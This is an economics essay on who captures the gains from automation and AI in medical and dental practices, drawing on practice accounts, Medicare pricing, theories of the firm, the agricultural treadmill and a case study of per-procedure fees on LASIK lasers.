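# Who keeps the gains from automation: independent professionals, or the companies that supply and organise them?

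## How a practice earns money and how a gain from automation is divided

Doctors and dentists use machines and software to do part of their work. A milling machine cuts a dental crown in the office while the patient waits, and an artificial intelligence (AI) program listens to a visit and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type that evening. Tools like these can earn a practice more money by letting it treat more patients in a day or spend less on each one. The practice rarely keeps all of the gain. The tool's maker charges for the tool, a company that manages or brands the practice may take a percentage, and insurers and patients may eventually pay less for the treatment. This division affects whether doctors and dentists can make a living as owners of small businesses. It also affects whether professionals in general would own AI or rent it from a few companies if it came to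 do much of their work.

An independent practitioner is a licensed professional who owns all or part of a practice and keeps its profit. The gain from a tool is the revenue it adds plus the costs it saves the practice, at the old price and before the practice pays anyone for the tool. The gain counts only money, so it is zero if a doctor uses a saved half hour to go home early, even though the doctor is better off.

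### The practice's accounts

The owner of a practice keeps what is left of its fees after costs. *Dental Practices by the Numbers* (2025), by the American accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, averages the 2024 books of the firm's dental clients. The figures below are its averages for general dental practices that collect between $725,000 and $1.2 million a year.

| | Average per practice | Share of fees |
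|---|---|---|
| Fees collected | $967,411 | 100% |
| Staff pay and benefits | $275,002 | 28% |
| Supplies and outside laboratories | $116,288 | 12% |
| Premises and equipment | $90,567 | 9% |
| Administration | $113,734 | 12% |
| Owner's insurance, pension, travel and similar | $35,393 | 4% |
| Left before the owner's pay | $336,427 | 35% |

Different tools reduce different expenses. A machine that makes crowns in the office cuts the laboratory bill, which is $55,604 of the total. Software that books appointments or files insurance claims can reduce the $108,577 spent on office staff pay, but only if the practice then pays for fewer hours. The owner keeps more than 35% of the revenue from extra patients. If the same staff in the same rooms treat one more patient, the main added cost is supplies and laboratory work, about 12 cents per dollar of revenue, and most of the other 88 cents goes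 to the owner.

The cost of the tools themselves is spread across several expense lines. These practices recorded $14,155 in depreciation (the yearly loss in value of things they own) and paid $7,754 in interest, some of it no doubt on loans for other purposes. They spent $222 on equipment leases. Practices with more than $1.8 million in fees spent $14,888 on leases in 2024, up from $442 the year before, though one or two large contracts can move an average like that.

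An accounting firm's clients are not a random sample of dentists, but national survey figures from the American Dental Association (ADA) show a similar margin. Using the ADA's 2023 figures, Becker's Dental's *Average net incomes of private practice dentists* reports that general dentists who own their practices earned $228,220 on average, and Becker's Dental's *The average practice expense per dentist passed $500K in 2023* reports that their expenses averaged $496,790 each. Together these imply that the owner keeps about 31 cents of each dollar of revenue, close to the accounting firm's 35, although the dollar amounts are a good deal lower. The ADA Health Policy Institute's *Trends in dentists' income, revenue and hours worked* reports that practices' expenses grew 4.9% over five years while their revenue grew 1.4%, which has put pressure on the margin.

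Part of the owner's income is pay for work, since the owner drills, fills and examines as an employee would. The rest is a return on ownership, which comes from the equipment, the practice's name and patient list, and whatever the staff bring in above their wages. In the ADA survey, employed general dentists earned $177,110 in 2023, about $51,000 less than owners. That gap is a rough measure of the return on ownership, but it probably overstates it, because owners also manage the business and may be older or work longer hours. If owners worked a sixth more hours than employees, for example, the extra hours at an employee's rate would explain nearly $30,000 of the gap.

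A bigger practice raises its owner's return by less than its revenue would suggest. Practices in the accounting firm's middle group collected $1,387,934 on average, about $420,000 more than those in the group of smaller practices. But they paid $127,322 to associates (dentists who work for the owner) and had higher costs elsewhere. Counting the owner's benefits as income, the owner's side received $424,585, compared with $371,820 in the smaller practices. Most of the additional revenue went to suppliers and the people who did the additional work.

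The distinction matters because an automated tool can raise one kind of income and lower the other. When an employed dentist makes crowns faster on the employer's machine, the gain goes first to the employer, and the dentist gets some of it only through a raise or a bonus. A dentist who owns the practice has a claim on the gain from the start.

### How Medicare sets a fee

How long the owner can hold on to a gain depends on who sets the price. The clearest case is Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers mainly people over 65. It assigns each medical service a number of relative value units (RVUs), a measure of the service's size, and multiplies them by a dollar rate called the conversion factor. The formula, as laid out in MedPAC's *Physician and other health professional payment system* (2022), is:

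fee = [(work RVUs × local work index) + (practice expense RVUs × local expense index) + (malpractice RVUs × local malpractice index)] × conversion factor

The indices adjust for local costs. In a place where every index equals 1, a hypothetical service might have 2.0 RVUs for the doctor's work, 1.8 for practice expenses such as rent and staff, and 0.2 for malpractice insurance, for a total of 4. The conversion factor for most doctors is about $33.40 in 2026 and $32.63 in 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026), so the fee falls from $133.60 to $130.52. Medicare typically pays 80% and the patient 20%. The fee falls mostly because a temporary increase ends, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), and the change has little to do with how efficiently anyone works.

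Medicare bases the fee on the resources "typically used" for the service, not on what a particular doctor spends, according to *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs the programme. A doctor who buys a tool and does the invented service in half the time still collects $133.60, and keeps the whole saving until Medicare lowers the RVUs. Medicare has begun to do this, and Hall Render, a law firm, describes a 2.5% cut from 2026 in the work RVUs of most services that are not priced by time. For psychotherapy and other timed services, a shorter session earns a smaller fee.

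The fee also depends on where the doctor works. In the doctor's own office, it covers the full range of resources, including equipment, but in a hospital it covers only the doctor's own part. A surgeon who operates with a hospital's robot therefore receives no payment for the robot, however much it saves.

Doctors have little room to raise Medicare prices. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* (2025) explains that participating doctors accept Medicare's fee as payment in full, while non-participating doctors may add up to 15%. Doctors who opt out of Medicare agree prices privately with their patients, but only 1% of non-paediatric doctors had opted out in 2024. Medicare covers little dentistry, so most dentists deal with private insurers, whose contracts specify dentists' fees, and with patients who pay for themselves.

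For a service that patients pay for in cash, such as cosmetic treatment, the practice sets the price and patients can go elsewhere. If a tool makes the treatment cheaper to provide, the practice does not have to charge less. The price tends to fall once competitors have the same tool and use it to win patients, which may take months in a crowded city and years in a small town with one dentist.

### Dividing the gain

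Whatever the source of the fees, simple bookkeeping splits the gain:

**what the practitioner keeps = gain − supplier's fees − organiser's share − fall in price**

The supplier is the company that provides the tool. An organiser is a company that runs or brands practices, such as a franchisor, a management company or a hospital group. The fall in price is the amount insurers and patients save on the same treatment.

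In an invented example, a practice gains $200 per crown from a tool for making dental crowns, through a smaller laboratory bill and shorter appointments. The tool's supplier charges $60 per crown, and competition and insurers push the price of a crown down by $40. Of the remaining $100, the practice's manager takes 30%, or $30, and the dentist keeps $70.

The dentist, who does the work and holds the licence, gets 35% of the gain. The supplier gets 30%, patients and insurers 20%, and the manager 15%. The supplier's $60 is revenue, some of which pays for building and servicing the tool.

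Small changes in a contract can shift these shares a lot. If the manager's 30% applied to the whole $200, before the supplier's fee and the fall in price, the manager would take $60 and the dentist would keep $40. A dentist with no manager would keep $100. The shares also depend on timing. A supplier's fee starts on the first day, while the price may take years to fall, so a dentist who adopts early can keep more for a while than one who adopts late.

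### Ways to hold a tool

Instead of paying the supplier $60 per crown, a practice can buy the tool outright, borrow to buy it, lease it for a fixed monthly sum or for payments that depend on use, subscribe to it, or give the supplier a share of revenue. These arrangements differ in who loses money when the tool is idle, who can change the terms, and who profits when use grows.

| Way of holding | Who bears the cost of idle time | Who can change the terms | Who profits if use grows |
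|---|---|---|---|
| Buying outright | The practice | Nobody, for the machine itself; the maker can raise prices for parts, repairs and software | The practice |
| Loan | The practice | The lender, only as the loan contract allows | The practice |
| Fixed lease | The practice, until the lease ends | The leasing company, at renewal | The practice, during the lease |
| Usage-based lease | The leasing company, apart from any minimum payment | The leasing company, at renewal | Both |
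| Subscription | The practice, until it cancels | The vendor, at each renewal | The practice if the fee is flat; the vendor too if it charges per user or per visit |
| Share of revenue | Both | Neither alone, until the contract ends | Both |

Suppose the dentist in the example could buy the crown machine for $60,000 instead of paying $60 per crown, and that it lasts five years and costs nothing else to run. If the practice makes 1,000 crowns in that time, the dentist keeps $70,000 either way. If it makes only 500, the machine costs $120 per crown, and the dentist keeps $14,000 by buying, against $35,000 under the per-crown fee. At 2,000 crowns the machine costs $30 per crown, and the dentist keeps $182,000 by buying, against $140,000. A dentist who buys therefore gains more from high volume but takes the risk of low volume. A fixed lease totalling $60,000 works out the same, except that the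 leasing company has the machine at the end, and a loan adds interest.

Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot and sells mostly to hospitals, offers both fixed and usage-based leases, generally for less than seven years. At the end of 2025, its customers owed it $1.1 billion in future lease payments that they could not cancel, excluding payments tied to use. The company tells investors that usage-based arrangements expose it to a greater risk of losing revenue (Quiver Quantitative, *Risk Factors Dashboard*). Even so, its revenue from usage-based leases grew from $216.5 million in 2023 to $530.9 million in 2025 (Intuitive Surgical, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it placed 468 robots, 131 of them on usage-based leases (Intuitive, 2026).

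A supplier can also profit from growing use of a machine it has sold by selling the parts that each procedure uses up. Hospitals that own a da Vinci surgical robot, for example, still buy its instruments from Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) told investors that its revenue from instruments and accessories rose in the first quarter of 2026 largely because surgeons did about 16% more da Vinci procedures.

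### Legal title and the right to the returns

The earnings from a machine can go to someone other than its legal owner. To record leases, the draft standard for national accounts in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) separates the legal owner, whom the law entitles to the benefits of an asset, from the economic owner, who can claim the benefits of using it "by virtue of accepting the associated risks". The two are often the same. When they differ, the legal owner has handed over the risks in return for agreed payments.

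A long fixed lease can separate legal ownership from economic ownership. The leasing company holds title to the crown machine and receives the same sum every month. The dentist profits if the machine runs all day and loses if it stands idle, and so is its economic owner for as long as the lease lasts. Under a usage-based lease with no minimum payment, the leasing company holds title and also bears most of the risk of idle time.

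The statisticians' definition links benefits to risks, but a contract can separate them. Some suppliers, including those of certain lasers, sell a machine and also charge a per-procedure fee, a payment each time the buyer uses it. Suppose the dentist in the example paid $60,000 for the crown machine and still owed the supplier $60 per crown. At 1,000 crowns, $40 per crown would remain before the manager's share, instead of $100. At 500, the dentist would lose $20 on every crown, while the supplier would still collect $60. The dentist would hold the title and bear all the risk of idle time, while the supplier would have a claim on the returns without that risk.

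The organiser's share can have a similar effect even when ownership of the equipment does not change. A dentist may own every machine in the practice outright and still owe a manager 30% of their earnings under a long-term contract.

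## Three views of who ends up with the gains

People who study new technology disagree about who profits most from it. Some expect a practitioner to keep most of the gain, because a tool earns nothing until someone with a licence and patients uses it. Others expect the gain to go to organisers, such as management companies, and to platforms, the companies that supply the tools a practice works through and set the terms for using them. The history of farming suggests that customers get it, since food kept getting cheaper as farmers adopted better machines and seeds. Most of these arguments come from other industries, so they need some adapting to fit a doctor's or dentist's practice.

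### Practitioners keep the gains

Companies that invent something often earn little from it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, explained that when rivals can easily copy a new product, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets. These are the other things a product needs before it earns money, such as a factory, a sales force or a trusted name. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, explain that the outcome depends on the combination of how well the innovator can protect the invention and who owns the specialised assets that go with it. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* adds a third factor, whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and notes that patents protect inventors less well in practice than in theory.

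In an independent dental practice, the dentist owns the complementary assets. A machine that makes crowns earns nothing without a licensed dentist, patients who trust that dentist, and some knowledge of which local families will pay for a same-day crown. The machine itself is easier to obtain if several companies make it. Suppose it brings a gain of $200 per crown and costs its maker $25 per crown to build and service. If two companies make equally good machines, they will undercut each other until the fee is close to $25, and the dentist will keep about $175 as long as the price of a crown stays the same. A lone maker could charge $190, since the dentist would still be $10 better off than without the machine.

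Dentists must also stay scarce to keep the gains. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, writes that expertise earns a premium if a task requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because most controllers could work as guards and few guards could replace a controller. Tools often raise the value of expertise. A nail gun saves a roofer time but is a hazard to a hobbyist, and controllers could do little without radar. Some tools lower it, as navigation apps did for London cab drivers who had spent years memorising the streets. Autor argues that AI can raise the value of expertise for people with the right training, as radar does for controllers, but he calls this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

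Autor's evidence comes from experiments on speed and quality. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56% faster, professionals with ChatGPT spent 40% less time on writing tasks, and customer-service agents became roughly 14% more productive. None of these results shows who kept the financial gains. In the writing and customer-service studies, the weakest or newest workers improved the most, which is a problem for anyone whose income depends on outperforming them.

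The main objection to the optimistic case for practitioners is that a tool that extends one person's expertise can extend a competitor's too. Autor welcomes this competition and hopes AI will temper doctors' monopoly on medical care. His model is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, after a long fight with the doctors' lobby over what the law would let them do.

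*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells an untrained person where to put the screwdriver, so airlines stop paying for skill. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, which is good for novices but may expose experienced mechanics to new competition. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so no incumbent loses. Of the five kinds of technology the paper distinguishes, only those that create new tasks clearly make workers' expertise more valuable. A program that helps any dentist plan an implant as well as a specialist does would be good for most dentists but bad for the specialist.

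Autor replies that demand for health care appears almost limitless and will grow as care gets cheaper, so a larger supply of experts need not leave each with less work. Independent practitioners who own a practice can also protect their income by hiring a nurse practitioner and keeping part of what the nurse brings in. But demand for care does not guarantee demand for the practitioner. In an experiment that Autor describes, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode the AI when its predictions were confident and deferred to it when they were uncertain. Autor concludes that doctors need training to use such tools, but an insurer could as easily conclude that it should pay for the AI's reading alone.

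Under Teece's theory, companies as well as licensed professionals can own the complementary assets. A management company may own the premises, the brand and the contracts with insurers. The company that supplies a practice's record system may control the connection that every other program needs. Where they do, the theory predicts that they will profit from a new tool, whoever invented it.

### Platforms and organisers keep the gains

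Suppose a dentist pays $500 a month for the software that holds the practice's records. After a few years, moving to a rival would cost the practice $30,000 in lost data, retraining and cancelled appointments. The vendor can then raise the price to almost $1,000 a month, because the dentist would need about five years at the old price to recover the cost of switching. Economists call this hold-up, where one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other then demands better terms.

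Contracts cannot fully prevent hold-up, because nobody can foresee everything they should cover. In the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in every situation that the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore determines what each side can fall back on if talks fail, and a side with a better fallback gets a better deal.

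In a hypothetical case, a dentist and a management company together earn $100,000 a year more than they could in other lines of work, and they split any gain from cooperating evenly.

- If the dentist owns the premises and equipment, the dentist could earn $60,000 of the $100,000 without the company, and the company could earn none of it without the dentist. Cooperation adds $40,000. The dentist gets $80,000 and the company $20,000.
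- If the company owns the premises and equipment, it could earn $40,000 with a different dentist, and this dentist would have nothing extra to fall back on. Cooperation adds $60,000. The company gets $70,000 and the dentist $30,000.

Ownership also affects how hard people try. Suppose the dentist could spend $15,000 worth of time getting to know local schools and family doctors, which would bring in $20,000 of extra profit, but only at this address. An owner would make the effort, because they could earn that $20,000 even without the company. A dentist who owns nothing could not take the extra business elsewhere and would get only half of the profit in the next negotiation, $10,000, which is less than the time is worth. Under the theory, the person whose effort matters most should be the owner, and in a small practice that has usually been the practitioner.

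AI may change the advice. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens once software can record that knowledge and send it to a head office. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running cafés for a franchise. The parties divide their joint profit by the Shapley value, which pays each one the average of what it adds over every order in which they could come together. A manager whose effort creates extra profit then receives:

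- one third of what the effort adds when everyone works together
- one sixth of what it adds when only the manager and headquarters work together
- one half of what it adds when the manager works alone

If the effort adds a dollar in each case, a manager who owns the café and its ovens gets the whole dollar. A manager who owns nothing gets 50 cents, because the manager can't produce anything without the ovens.

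Headquarters has an advantage of its own if the cafés are worth more under a single plan. In the model, joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. A manager without headquarters can realise only a fraction α of the value that the effort has with headquarters. Central ownership gives a manager a stronger incentive than local ownership when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

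**λ > 1 + 3α**

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the assets, so central ownership is sure to produce more in total under this condition. It can produce more even when the condition fails. To guarantee that central ownership produces more, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5 if α is 0.5, or by more than 1.3 if α is 0.1.

As long as only the manager knows how to run the café, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager, and total profit is higher if the manager owns them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this dependence on the manager by turning the manager's know-how into data that headquarters can own. In a dental practice, the equivalent know-how would be a sense of which patients tend to miss appointments and which will agree to a treatment plan, and practice software can learn both from its records.

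AI also lets headquarters keep track of more outlets. With N outlets, of which headquarters can follow K at once, the condition becomes

**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))**

In a chain of 100 practices with α at 0.1, coordination must multiply the value of effort more than 4.4 times if headquarters can follow 25 practices, but only about 1.1 times if it can follow all 100.

The American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies worked this way in the 1980s. Its software told each shop when to bake, which cookies to favour and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. A head office could therefore take over decisions long before modern AI, though baking cookies requires less judgement than treating patients.

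The model also shows which arrangement produces the most total profit, which is a separate question from who keeps it. The parties choose the owner at the outset, so a dentist who sells a practice can ask for a price that includes some of the future gains. A younger dentist who takes a job there has no practice to sell. In that case, the gains from central ownership go partly to the generation of dentists who sell and partly to the buyers.

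*From human capital to asset ownership* (Tholen, 2026) is about who owns the AI itself. The sociologist Gerbrand Tholen calls AI a "productive rentier asset", one that does part of the work and also earns money for its owners, who restrict access to it. Tholen describes three ways its owners keep it scarce. First, only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest models and their data centres, and one company, Nvidia, makes over 80% of high-performance AI chips. Second, AI companies rent out access by subscription or by use instead of selling the product. Third, they keep their models and training data private, so customers that have built their work around one system find it costly to leave.

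On this account, competition among AI companies may not be enough for professionals to keep the gains. If ten companies offer AI scribes, the programs that draft doctors' notes, competition may keep subscriptions cheap. But if those companies all rent models and computing from the same few suppliers, the suppliers can take part of the gain through what they charge the scribe companies. Competition can also weaken professionals' bargaining power by making AI cheap, because the easier it is to buy a substitute for their expertise, the less they can charge for it.

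Many companies selling AI applications lose money, which is a difficulty for Tholen's argument. Tholen replies that the losses belong to an investment phase and that the means of charging for access are already in place. Marxist critics object that true rent should show up as profits persistently above the average, and Tholen answers that the argument concerns how the income arises, not how large it is. But who ends up with the gain depends on the size of that income. Economic rent in the usual sense is income above what it takes to keep a person or an asset in its present use. A supplier that charges for access but never earns more than its costs has no economic rent, and the gain has gone to its customers or to someone further along the chain.

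Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that AI can also give independent owners the knowledge that companies hold. In a franchise, the manual often already covers the local routines, while headquarters has the hard-won skills in marketing, purchasing and planning. If AI can supply those skills, a franchisee may no longer need the franchisor. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and a dentist could perhaps handle insurance claims, advertising and staffing as well as a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

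Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but reply that central ownership still prevails where the gains from coordination are large. Whether they are large in dentistry and medicine is an open question, since much of the work happens between one practitioner and one patient and the gains from running many practices together may be modest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list professional licensing among the rules that could keep decisions in local hands. A dentist who replaces a management company with AI may end up paying a platform instead, and how much the dentist keeps would then depend on the platform's prices. Goldfarb's argument relies on AI spreading widely, which is more likely if there are several competing models and models that anyone can download.

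### Patients and insurers get the gains

American farmers adopted many improvements in the twentieth century, and much of the benefit went to consumers. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, reports that the real price of farm products fell by half. The average household spent 22% of its disposable income on food eaten at home in 1950 and 7% in 1998. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) attributes the long fall in prices to supply growing faster than demand, as farmers became more productive and planted more land.

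Willard Cochrane, an agricultural economist, explained in the 1950s why farmers kept adopting new methods that did not leave them better off as a group. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, a page from an international assessment of farm research, describes his model, the agricultural treadmill. The first farmers to use a better method sell at the old price and make a windfall profit. Others copy them, total output rises and the price falls. Farmers who have not yet changed now earn less for the same work, so they must adopt the method just to recover. Those who cannot eventually leave farming, and the remaining farmers take over their land.

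The same thing could happen with crowns. In the invented city below, every dentist makes 200 crowns a year, charges $1,200 for each and spends $700 on it. That leaves $500, just enough to make the work worthwhile. A new machine cuts the cost by $200, but its supplier charges $60 per crown, so a dentist with the machine spends $560.

| | Price of a crown | Yearly profit with the machine | Yearly profit without it |
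|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $1,200 | – | $100,000 |
| Years 1–2: a few dentists have it | $1,200 | $128,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 3–5: half have it and cut prices to win patients | $1,130 | $114,000 | $86,000 |
| From year 6: nearly all have it | $1,060 | $100,000 | $72,000 |

A dentist who buys the machine in year 1 earns an extra $98,000 over five years. One who waits until year 6 has lost $42,000 by then, and buying the machine only restores the old income. After that, the machine still saves each practice $40,000 a year before the supplier's fee. The supplier collects $12,000 of this, and patients and insurers get the other $28,000. Dentists keep none of the savings, but they can't afford to give up the machine because their profit would fall to $72,000.

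Richard Levins, an economist at the University of Minnesota, was interested in the supplier's steady income in this example. In *A New Generation of Power* (2000), he complained that economists kept asking why farmers ride the treadmill and seldom asked who built it. Between 1950 and 1960, American farmers' gross income rose by $5.5 billion and their net income fell by $2.4 billion, while companies that sold tractors, seed and chemicals grew quickly. These companies wanted higher output and lower crop prices, and they profited from each new round of purchases.

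Levins (2001), in *An Essay on Farm Income*, shows how landowners could also take what was left. Suppose an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow. A farmer who owns the land keeps the remaining $100. If the farmer rents, other farmers bid for the same acre. One offers $10 in rent and keeps $90, the next offers $20, and so on until the rent reaches $80, because nobody will work for less than the remaining $20. Land is the scarce complement here, much as Teece's theory would predict, and farming skill is not scarce enough to earn a premium. For practitioners, the equivalent of land could be a place in an insurer's network or a well-located office owned by an organiser.

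The treadmill requires thousands of small sellers, none of whom can control the price, and customers who buy little more when the price falls. Dentists and doctors do not fit this well. A town may have only three dentists, the law limits who can join them, and a patient with toothache or good insurance may not compare prices. Surgeons do not compete on price when Medicare sets the fee. Practitioners could therefore stay in the first rows of the table for many years.

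However, a buyer with enough power can lower the price even when sellers don't compete. Medicare did this recently by cutting work RVUs, and private insurers can press for lower fees when they renew contracts. Under a fee schedule, the cut also reaches doctors who never bought the tool, just as the fall in crop prices reached farmers who kept the old methods. The timing differs, because a fee cut depends on when the insurer notices the saving and how soon it acts.

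People on a treadmill can still prosper. According to Gardner, the average farm family earned less than other families in 1950 but more by 1998. By then, however, farming supported far fewer families. If practices followed the same course, the remaining practitioners could do well, but independent practices would be fewer and larger.

### The questions that divide them

A supplier that charges by use shares in the gain from every extra patient, but competition limits its fee to roughly what a rival charges plus the customer's cost of switching. If a rival charges $60 per dental crown, and switching would cost a practice $30,000 spread over its next 1,000 crowns, the current supplier can charge up to about $90 per crown. Practitioners do best when several suppliers compete and switching is cheap. Some suppliers do charge by use, as Intuitive does with its surgical robots.

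**Do organisers add more than they take?** A dentist who earns $300,000 alone and joins a management company that takes 30% of profit needs the practice's profit to rise 43%, to about $429,000, to break even. An organiser might achieve this through cheaper supplies, better rates from insurers or more patients. Property-rights theory implies that the later years also matter, because a dentist who has given up the premises and patient records will be in a weaker position when the contract comes up for renewal. AI could make the organiser's help more valuable or, as Goldfarb expects, easier to do without.

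**Who sets the price?** Competition should lower the prices patients pay in cash, as it did for farm products, while an insurer's fee falls only when the insurer cuts it. A practice that patients seek out for its reputation can hold its price the longest. In each case the supplier and organiser may still take much of the gain, since a stable price only leaves more for them and the practitioner to divide.

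Practitioners' bargaining power depends on how few people are licensed to do their work. Lawmakers could weaken it by letting nurses, other professionals or AI do more of that work. AI can also weaken it without any change in the law. If AI lets each of a city's 100 dentists treat 50% more patients, the city has the equivalent of 150 dentists, and fees will face downward pressure unless demand grows too.

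**Can practitioners own the AI?** A dentist who buys a milling machine can keep using it for years, but most AI comes by subscription, which the vendor can reprice or withdraw. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, would be closer to the milling machine. Practitioners could also fall back on it when negotiating with vendors, so even if most never used it, vendors could not charge much more than it costs to run.

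## Buying or leasing equipment: lasers, surgical robots and dental milling machines

Makers can often keep charging for a machine after they sell it, so a practice that buys one outright may not keep everything the machine earns beyond its price. Eye surgeons in the 1990s paid a fee for every operation with lasers they already owned, and hospitals that own the leading surgical robot must keep buying instruments that stop working after a set number of uses. Owning makes more sense for dentists who mill crowns in the office, provided they make enough of them.

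### Eye lasers

An excimer laser corrects sight by reshaping the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Surgeons first used it on the surface of the cornea, in photorefractive keratectomy (PRK), and later mostly under a thin flap, in LASIK. Patients usually pay for the surgery themselves, so no insurer sets the price. In the mid-1990s, American surgeons could buy the laser from only two companies, Summit Technology and Visx, because no other maker had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

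In June 1992, three years before the first of them won that approval, the two companies put most of their patents for the procedure into a joint partnership, Pillar Point Partners. The partnership charged $250 each time a surgeon used either company's laser, and the companies split the money by a set formula. In March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, charged both companies with fixing prices. It argued that they could have competed, because each had developed its own technology, but that the partnership left neither with a reason to charge surgeons less than $250. Patients were paying $1,500 to $2,250 per procedure at the time, so the fee was 11% to 17% of the price. The FTC estimated that the arrangement had overcharged consumers by $30 million in a year, equal to the whole fee on 120,000 procedures.

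The companies settled the price-fixing charge without admitting to breaking the law. According to the FTC, the settlement barred them from agreeing on fees and required each to license its pooled patents to the other for free. It also let surgeons who had agreed to pay the fee stop using their lasers without penalty, though this did little to help those who had already paid for the machine.

Visx was still charging the $250 fee in early 2000, after the pool had ended. Each company could see what the other charged, and at first surgeons had few other lasers to choose from. New makers then entered the market, including Nidek, a Japanese company that sold its laser in the United States with no per-procedure fee. In Healio's *Excimer industry shaken after tumultuous week* (2000), Nidek's managers said they included development costs in the purchase price, as equipment makers had traditionally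 done, and one of them called the fee a "rental" charge on a device that doctors already owned. Liz Dávila, Visx's chief operating officer, replied that no company makes money on equipment alone and that the fee paid for research and service.

On 22 February 2000, Visx cut its fee to $100. Kincade (2000) reported in *Visx sparks price war among eye-laser firms* that Visx had about 80% of the lasers installed in the country and that most of its competitors followed within 24 hours.

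| Laser maker | Per-procedure fee before the cut | Fee after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Visx | $250 | $100, plus $10 for each key card |
| Summit | $250 | $100 or $150, depending on the laser |
| LaserSight | $260 planned, half of it refundable if Visx lost a patent case | $130 |
| Bausch & Lomb | Not yet on the market | $100 |
| Nidek | None | None |

Dávila said that Visx wanted to enlarge the market by making surgery affordable to younger patients with mild short sight. Stock analysts thought Visx was losing customers to Nidek, and she conceded that it had lost some. The two explanations could both be true. Bausch & Lomb said it needed no rights to anyone else's patents, so its $100 fee was not a royalty it had to pass on. The fee matched what the market leader had just announced. The per-procedure fee seems to have depended less on costs than on how many other lasers a surgeon could buy.

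Visx brought four legal actions for patent infringement against owners of Nidek lasers, including doctors. Nidek paid for their defence.

### Who got the $150

The fee cut saved surgeons somewhat less than $150 per eye, partly because Visx stopped refunding the fee when a patient needed a second treatment. Dávila gave the example of a surgeon who bought 100 key cards a month, the cards that Visx sold for use of the laser. The monthly cost fell from $25,000 to $10,800, which includes extra cards for the roughly 8% of patients who need retreatment. Her sum left out the new $10 charge per card, which raises the new cost to $11,880 and reduces the saving to about $131 per eye.

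Seeing who ended up with it requires comparing the fee with what patients paid. *You Aren’t Charging Enough for LASIK*, an article in CRST, a trade magazine for eye surgeons, gives average prices from the survey firm Market Scope. The last row below is the price less the fee, assuming the fee stayed at $100 until 2002.

| Per eye | Late 1990s | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price to the patient | $2,000 | $1,750 | $1,600 |
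| Visx's fee | $250 | $100 | $100 |
| Left for the practice, before its other costs | $1,750 | $1,650 | $1,500 |

By 2002 patients were paying $400 less per eye. The laser maker gave up $150 of that and the practice $250. Surgeons did not keep the savings from the lower laser fee even briefly, because the average price in 2000 had already fallen by more than the fee had.

Surgeons probably passed the fee cut on to patients, since they were competing for them and everyone with a Visx laser saved roughly the same amount. The fee cut accounts for at most $150 of the fall in price. In CRST's *Retail Pricing in Refractive Surgery, Part II*, Shareef Mahdavi, a marketing consultant to device makers and surgeons, blames discounting for most of the fall. The number of patients had grown quickly from 1997 to 2000, and surgeons and corporate chains cut prices because they expected cheaper surgery to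 bring in many more. Some laser makers encouraged the price cuts.

The number of operations fell by 10% to 15% in each of the next three years instead of rising, and Mahdavi concludes that fear, not price, was keeping people away. His figures do not prove this, because price and quantity sold usually fall together when demand falls, and in these years the stock market crashed and the economy went into recession. Mahdavi answers that cosmetic surgery grew in the same period. That suggests the economy was not the only cause, but it does not show how many patients LASIK would have had at $2,000.

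Mahdavi estimates that the discounts cost more than $335,000 per surgeon over three years. He multiplies the number of operations by the fall in price, so he assumes that as many patients would have come at the old price. He also leaves out the lower laser fee. If the price fell by about $400 and the fee by $150, the loss would be nearer $210,000. Mahdavi has an interest in higher prices, having run Visx's marketing when it launched its laser in the United States, but even the lower figure is large.

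Visx did not gain either. It would have needed more than twice as many operations to make up for the lower fee, and its shares fell 24% within days of the announcement. Still, a supplier paid per operation has reason to want cheaper surgery. Dávila pointed out that Visx's fee was 10% of the price when surgery on two eyes cost $5,000, but would have been 25% at $2,000, too much for surgeons to bear if prices were to come down. Suppliers on the agricultural treadmill had a similar interest in high output and low crop prices.

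Later in the decade the average price of the surgery rose again, to between $2,000 and $2,200, as surgeons adopted lasers that could cut the flap or tailor the correction to each eye, which had their own costs. CRST still lists royalties among the expenses of each operation about 20 years after the fee cut, and practices that counted all their expenses were spending $1,600 to $1,900 per eye.

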